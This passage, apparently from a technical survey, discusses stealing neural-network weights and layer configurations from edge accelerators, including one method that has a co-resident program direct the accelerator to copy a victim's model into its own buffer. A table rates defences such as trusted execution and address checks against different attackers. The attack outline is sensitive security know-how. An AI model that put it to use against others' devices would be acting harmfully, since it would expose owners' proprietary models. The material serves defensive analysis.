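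The design makes stealing a network plausible, though Danduri and Machiry's abstract doesn't mention it and Danduri's slides don't describe it. While the victim's network runs, its weights and commands are often in memory that the accelerator can read. An attacker who found them could order the accelerator to copy them into the attacker's own output buffer, then learn the layers and their settings from the commands without side-channel analysis. This would work even if the model file in storage were encrypted. The attacker would still have to run code on the device, which is easy on a phone that accepts outside apps and much harder on a locked camera.

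One remedy is for the driver to check every address before passing a command to the accelerator. Danduri and Machiry propose checking addresses on demand, which slowed the accelerator by about 15 per cent in simulation. *FlexServe* instead restricts the chip's page tables so that the chip can't reach ordinary memory in protected mode.

### Which defence stops which attacker

*Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (2019) classifies attackers partly by level of access, from sending queries to probing buses or the inside of a chip. The table applies the same idea to attackers who want a network's configuration. It leaves out those who only query a model through its public interface, because none of these defences affects what the model's answers reveal.

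| Defence | Program on the same chip | Owner or operator, using software only | Receiver nearby | Probe on the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU per customer | Stops it, though programs elsewhere in the server may still learn something | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Hardware partitions | Stops most contention, but not delays in the driver | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Restricted counters and power readings | Stops direct readings, but not timing | No effect | No effect | No effect |
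| FPGA circuit checks | Stop ring oscillators, but hardly stop delay chains | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Locked boot and signed models | Stop it if the device accepts no outside programs | Stop copying of the model file | Stop templates from the victim's board, but not from an identical one | Stop templates from the victim's board, but not from an identical one |
| Address checks on the accelerator | Stop reading of another program's memory, but not timing | No effect | No effect | No effect |
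| Trusted execution | Stops reading of the model, but not timing | Stops reading of the model, but not of transfer sizes | No effect | Stops simple copying from the bus, but not interposer attacks or emissions |
| Oblivious memory | Little effect on timing | Hides which data the chip uses, but not how much | No effect | Hides addresses, but not totals or emissions |
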